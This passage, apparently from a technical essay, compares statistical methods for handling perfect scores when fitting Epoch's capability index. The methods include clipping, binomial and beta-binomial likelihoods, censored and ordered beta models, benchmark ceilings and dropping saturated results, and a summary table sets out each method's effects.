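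*Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends similar methods for small benchmarks. The usual error bar for a benchmark score is calculated from √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. At a perfect score, p is 1 and the error bar has zero width, as if the test had measured the model's success rate exactly. In 80,000 simulated data sets with 3 to 100 questions, these error bars were too narrow, especially for the smallest tests.

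One alternative that performed well starts with a flat prior for the success rate. The posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters 1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers. For 41 right answers out of 41, the 90% credible interval runs from 93.1% to 99.9%. If ARC-AGI had 41 questions, its curve would convert that interval to a range from about 158 to 177 ECI points. A perfect score causes no difficulty because this beta distribution describes uncertainty about the success rate rather than the scatter of observed scores.

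However, the binomial assumes that scores differ from the curve only because of chance in answering individual questions, which is a serious weakness. On a 500-question benchmark, this implies a typical deviation of only 2.2 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%. Real deviations can be larger, since some models are unusually good or bad at particular kinds of task. If the perfect score in the worked example came from 500 questions, the binomial would raise the estimate by 6.4 points, more than three times as much as Epoch's clip value does. A special strength in abstract puzzles would then count as near-certain proof of high general capability.

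A beta-binomial distribution allows for both kinds of variation. It first draws the model's success rate on the benchmark from a beta distribution around the curve, then draws the right answers at that rate. The probability of a perfect score is the product of n fractions:

[μφ ÷ φ] × [(μφ + 1) ÷ (φ + 1)] × … × [(μφ + n − 1) ÷ (φ + n − 1)]

In the beta-binomial, φ describes only the variation between models that chance in the answers doesn't explain, so it is higher than the precision in Epoch's version. If the total noise stays at 0.1 and there are 25 questions, chance explains all of the noise, and the beta-binomial gives the same 0.7-point shift as the binomial. With 500 questions and the same total noise, most of the noise comes from differences between models, and the shift is 1.6 points.

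The next table shows how strongly a perfect score on 500 questions favours an ECI of 160.3 over 155.

| Treatment | Factor in favour of 160.3 |
|---|---:|
| Beta distribution, clipped at 0.999 | 1,800 |
| Binomial | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Beta-binomial | 400 |

Under the beta-binomial, the weight of a perfect score still grows with the logarithm of n, much as it grows under clipping when the clip value moves closer to 1. Unlike the clip value, which the modeler chooses, n is a property of the benchmark.

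Bowyer and colleagues use the beta-binomial for a related case, where a benchmark's questions are not independent. Some reading tests, for example, ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. In their simulations, methods that ignored this grouping gave error bars that were too narrow. A benchmark with 45 questions can therefore provide less information than 45 independent questions would.

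*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers a broader framework and software for analysing AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points each. Its models are hierarchical, so estimates for sparse evaluations can draw on data from related ones, as Epoch's estimates of slopes and noise levels already do. A version of the ECI based on correct answers could keep this structure and change only the likelihood.

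The main obstacle is the data. Epoch would need the number of scored questions for every benchmark in the index, but not the results for each question. Some scores are averages over several runs, and four attempts at each of 45 problems do not give 180 independent answers. Other benchmarks may award partial credit or measure something other than right answers. Epoch would also have to stop correcting scores for guessing before the fit, because a corrected score no longer corresponds to a whole number of right answers. It could instead include guessing in the curve by setting the expected raw score to g + (1 − g)μ, where g is the score expected from guessing.

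### Treating 100% as "at least this high"

Statisticians call a measurement censored when the instrument has reached its limit and the true value may lie beyond it. Kosmidis and Zeileis apply this idea to the children's reading test discussed earlier. A perfect score means a child's ability was high enough to complete every task, but it doesn't show how much higher it was.

The likelihood of a censored perfect score is the probability of the whole range of values it could represent. With a beta distribution, the range has to start somewhere below 100%, because the probability of exactly 100% is zero. Half a question below a perfect score is a natural place:

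likelihood = P(Y ≥ 1 − 0.5 ÷ n)

Y is the score that the beta distribution would generate before rounding to a whole number of questions. As with the binomial, this likelihood levels off as capability rises, so a perfect score can't lower the estimate for a very strong model. Clipping can lower it slightly, as in the version of the example where the model's other scores placed it at 170.

Censoring doesn't always weaken the effect of a perfect score. With 500 questions, the range starts at 99.9% and the estimate rises by 2.2 points, slightly more than with clipping. Under the beta distribution, a model with an expected score of 88% has almost no chance of reaching that range, but a stronger model has a reasonable chance. The perfect score favours 160.3 over 155 by a factor of about 5,000, compared with 1,800 when the score is clipped. With 25 questions, the range starts at 98%, the factor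 falls to about 24 and the estimate rises by only 1.0 point.

Treating a perfect score as a range instead of a point removes one flaw, but the width of the range matters more than that change. Epoch would have to choose where the range starts, and basing that choice on the number of questions in each benchmark would make it less arbitrary.

A censored normal distribution (the two-limit tobit) avoids the choice. In this model, the underlying score can exceed 100%, and any value above 100% appears as a perfect score. If the underlying score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the perfect score in the example raises the estimate by 0.4 points.

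This version would suit the index poorly, however, because the logistic curve never rises above 100%. Even a model of unlimited capability would have an underlying score centred on 100%, so it would get a perfect score only half the time. Its other scores would average about 92%, which seems far too low for a model that finds every question easy. Kosmidis and Zeileis also note that the censored normal is less flexible than the beta and can't describe strongly lopsided data.

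### Giving 100% its own probability

Another group of methods keeps the beta distribution for scores between 0% and 100% and adds separate probabilities for the two end points. The simplest is the zero-and-one-inflated beta distribution. If α₀ is the probability of a zero and γ is the probability of a perfect score among the remaining results, the likelihood is

- α₀ for a score of 0%
- (1 − α₀) × γ for a score of 100%
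- (1 − α₀) × (1 − γ) × the beta density for any other score

If γ is the same for all AI models, a perfect score has no effect on the capability estimate. For perfect scores to affect the estimate, Epoch would need another curve for how γ depends on capability, and a benchmark with one or two perfect scores contains little information about that curve.

Separate curves can also lead to strange conclusions. Kubinec reanalysed data on the spread of voting rights in Europe, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. In the inflated model, higher national income in the previous period made both no suffrage and full suffrage more likely. The equivalent in the ECI would be a benchmark on which more capable models were more likely to score 0%.

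Kosmidis and Zeileis consider this approach unnatural for tests, because it assumes that one process produces perfect scores and another produces scores just below them. The same objection seems right for AI benchmarks. A model that solves all 41 problems is doing the same thing as one that solves 40, only slightly better or with more luck.

Kubinec's ordered beta regression links the three outcomes through a single scale. Applied to the ECI, it would give a perfect score the probability

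P(100%) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α(C − D) − k)))

The probability of a perfect score follows the benchmark's usual curve, moved up the capability scale by a cut point k, which the fit estimates. If k is 3, a model that the usual curve predicts will score 95% has an even chance of a perfect score. A second cut point is used in the same way to set the probability of a 0% score.

The perfect score in the worked example raises the estimate by only 0.2 points when k is 3, and by no more than about 0.3 points for any value of k. The formula has the same form as the probability of answering one question correctly, so a perfect score on a whole benchmark counts about as much as one right answer to a hard question.

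This seems too little for a large benchmark, and it creates a worse problem just below 100%. A score of 499 out of 500 still goes through the beta distribution, where 99.8% is strong evidence of high capability. It would raise the estimate by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 for 500 out of 500, so a model with one mistake would get a higher ECI than a model with none. Ordered beta regression may suit surveys better than benchmarks, because people answering surveys often choose the end of a scale for its own sake.

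Extended-support beta regression treats perfect scores and near-perfect scores more consistently. Kosmidis and Zeileis stretch the beta distribution by a margin u at each end, so that it runs from −u to 1 + u, and then record everything above 1 as exactly 1. The probability of a perfect score is

P(100%) = 1 − F((1 + u) ÷ (1 + 2u))

where F(x) is the probability that an ordinary beta distribution gives a value up to x. As u approaches zero, the method turns back into the ordinary beta distribution, and as u grows it approaches the censored normal.

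The margin u strongly affects the estimate. In the worked example, the perfect score raises the estimate by 1.3 points if u is 0.01 but by only 0.4 if u is 0.1. Unlike with the clip value, the data can help estimate u, because changing u doesn't change the observed scores. We can therefore compare how well different margins predict the number of perfect scores. Kosmidis and Zeileis average over many values of u and estimate their mean.

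The extended-support model was tested on an experiment in which 570 school pupils and pairs of pupils decided how much to invest in a lottery. About 5% always invested everything. The model described the number of extreme results well, while a beta distribution with adjusted scores predicted too many results near the ends and too few in the middle. However, the lottery data contained about 30 perfect results, and if the ECI data contain only a handful, the prior for u would largely determine the answer.

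### A ceiling below 100%

Benchmarks with faulty questions suggest changing the curve itself. The four-axis version of the index already fixes a guessing floor for each benchmark, and its developers suggest adding a ceiling, either fixed in advance or estimated from the data. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the expected score becomes

expected score = g + (c − g) ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, c is about 0.95. The fit can then treat 95% as the maximum achievable score when a group of strong models reaches it, instead of treating the last 5% as extremely difficult.

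A ceiling would also remove artificial perfect scores. For example, Epoch's correction for errors turns 29 right answers out of 48 on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 into a perfect score. With a ceiling of 60% in the curve, the score could stay at 60.4%, very close to what the curve predicts for a strong model. The fit could also distinguish 29 right answers from 33.

But a ceiling doesn't help with a raw score of 100%. It makes the score even more surprising, because no capability can produce an expected score above the ceiling. In the worked example, with a ceiling of 95% on ARC-AGI, the perfect score, clipped at 0.999, would raise the estimate by 2.1 points instead of 2.0. A perfect raw score is also evidence that the ceiling is too low, unless the model guessed the wrong answers in the key.

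Setting a good ceiling requires checking the benchmark's questions, and the information needed to judge them is often missing. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had graded one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others lacked enough information for a verdict. Estimating the ceiling from scores avoids this work but adds another unknown. If the best models have all stopped at 90%, the scores alone can't show whether the remaining questions are faulty or just very hard.

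The four-axis index addresses another cause of surprising scores by giving each test-taker separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. A perfect score on a puzzle benchmark would mainly raise puzzle ability instead of a general ability. The index predicts missing scores much better than its single-ability equivalent, but it needs extra assumptions about humans and model families for stable results. Even with those assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. It also keeps the beta distribution, so it would still need a way to handle exact 0s and 1s.

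### Dropping saturated results

Leaving out perfect scores is the easiest way to make the clip value irrelevant. Doing so would lose little information in the toy model of *a benchmark is a sensor*, where noise is constant.

The rule would bias the estimates because it selects results by their outcome. Suppose many equally capable models each have a 98% chance of solving each of 41 independent problems. About 44% of them would get a perfect score, and Epoch would drop those results. The remaining scores would average 96.4%. On ARC-AGI's curve, the difference between 98% and 96.4% corresponds to 2.8 ECI points. The benchmark would therefore make the models whose scores remain look weaker than they are, but it wouldn't lower the estimates for models that happened to get a perfect score.

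Discarding scores above a lower cutoff, such as 95%, would still cause a problem, because models slightly above the cutoff would lose a good result that models slightly below it keep. Kubinec's simulation also included a beta model that discarded all 0s and 1s. Its 90% intervals contained the true effect only 21% of the time, and it got the direction of the effect wrong in a quarter of cases.

Epoch AI could avoid selecting by outcome by dropping whole benchmarks once they became too easy. But it connects old benchmarks to new ones through models that were tested on several of them. Removing GSM8K, or even just the results above 90%, would remove the link that GPT-4o mini provides between early and recent models. Even if the ranking barely changed, the distances between models could change considerably, as they did when Zhu left out some benchmarks.

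### Publishing results for several clip values

Epoch could also keep its method and publish the index for several clip values, such as 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The index values of models without a perfect score might hardly change, although shared benchmarks or the anchor models could shift some of them.

For the reading test, Kosmidis and Zeileis varied the adjustment from a tenth to a millionth and plotted the strength of the evidence each time. A similar chart for the ECI would show which rankings stay the same under any reasonable adjustment. A fit without the perfect scores would also show how much of a model's score depends on them.

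Comparing results across a range of clip values needs no new data, only a few more fits. It would not correct the estimates or show which clip value is best. Epoch would also still have to choose the range. A narrow range could make the index look more robust than it is, while a very wide one would include values that few people would defend.

### How the treatments compare

The table gives the shift in the worked example for a perfect score on 25 questions and on 500. Where it gives only one figure, the number of questions doesn't affect the shift.

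| Treatment | Extra data needed | Arbitrary settings left | Shift, 25 / 500 questions | Likely effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Fixed clip value of 0.999 | None | Clip value | +2.0 | Current method |
| Clip value based on questions | Question counts | The 0.5 in the formula | +0.8 / +2.0 | Less weight for perfect scores on small benchmarks |
| Binomial | Right answers and question counts | None for the perfect score | +0.7 / +6.4 | Large benchmarks dominate |
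| Beta-binomial | Right answers and question counts | Priors for the noise | +0.7 / +1.6 | Less weight for perfect scores, especially on small benchmarks |
| Censored beta | Question counts | Start of the range | +1.0 / +2.2 | Perfect scores no longer lower very strong models |
| Zero-and-one-inflated beta, constant γ | None | Priors for the end points | 0 | Perfect scores have no direct effect |
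| Ordered beta | None, but needs enough perfect scores | Priors for the cut points | +0.2 | One mistake can give a higher ECI than none |
| Extended-support beta | None, but needs enough perfect scores | Prior for the margin | +0.4 to +1.3 | Smaller shifts that depend on the margin |
| Ceiling of 95%, clipped at 0.999 | Error rates | Clip value, and the ceiling if unknown | +2.1 | Fewer artificial perfect scores |
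| Dropping perfect scores | None | Definition of saturated | 0 | Biased estimates and weaker links |
| Several clip values | None | Range of values | +1.1 to +2.7 | Same scores, with the sensitivity visible |

The beta-binomial seems the most promising for benchmarks scored by the number of right answers. It uses the size of the benchmark and allows for differences between models, without changing perfect scores. Epoch could combine it with a ceiling for faulty questions. Benchmarks with other kinds of scores would need a different likelihood, perhaps the extended-support beta. Combining likelihoods would make the index harder to explain.

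A fair test would hide some of the scores, fit each version to the rest and compare how well they predict the hidden ones. The hidden scores would have to include perfect scores, left unadjusted, because likelihoods can't be meaningfully compared when each version adjusts the scores differently. With so few perfect scores available, the test might not show clearly which version is best, but it could at least rule out versions that predict far too many or too few of them.
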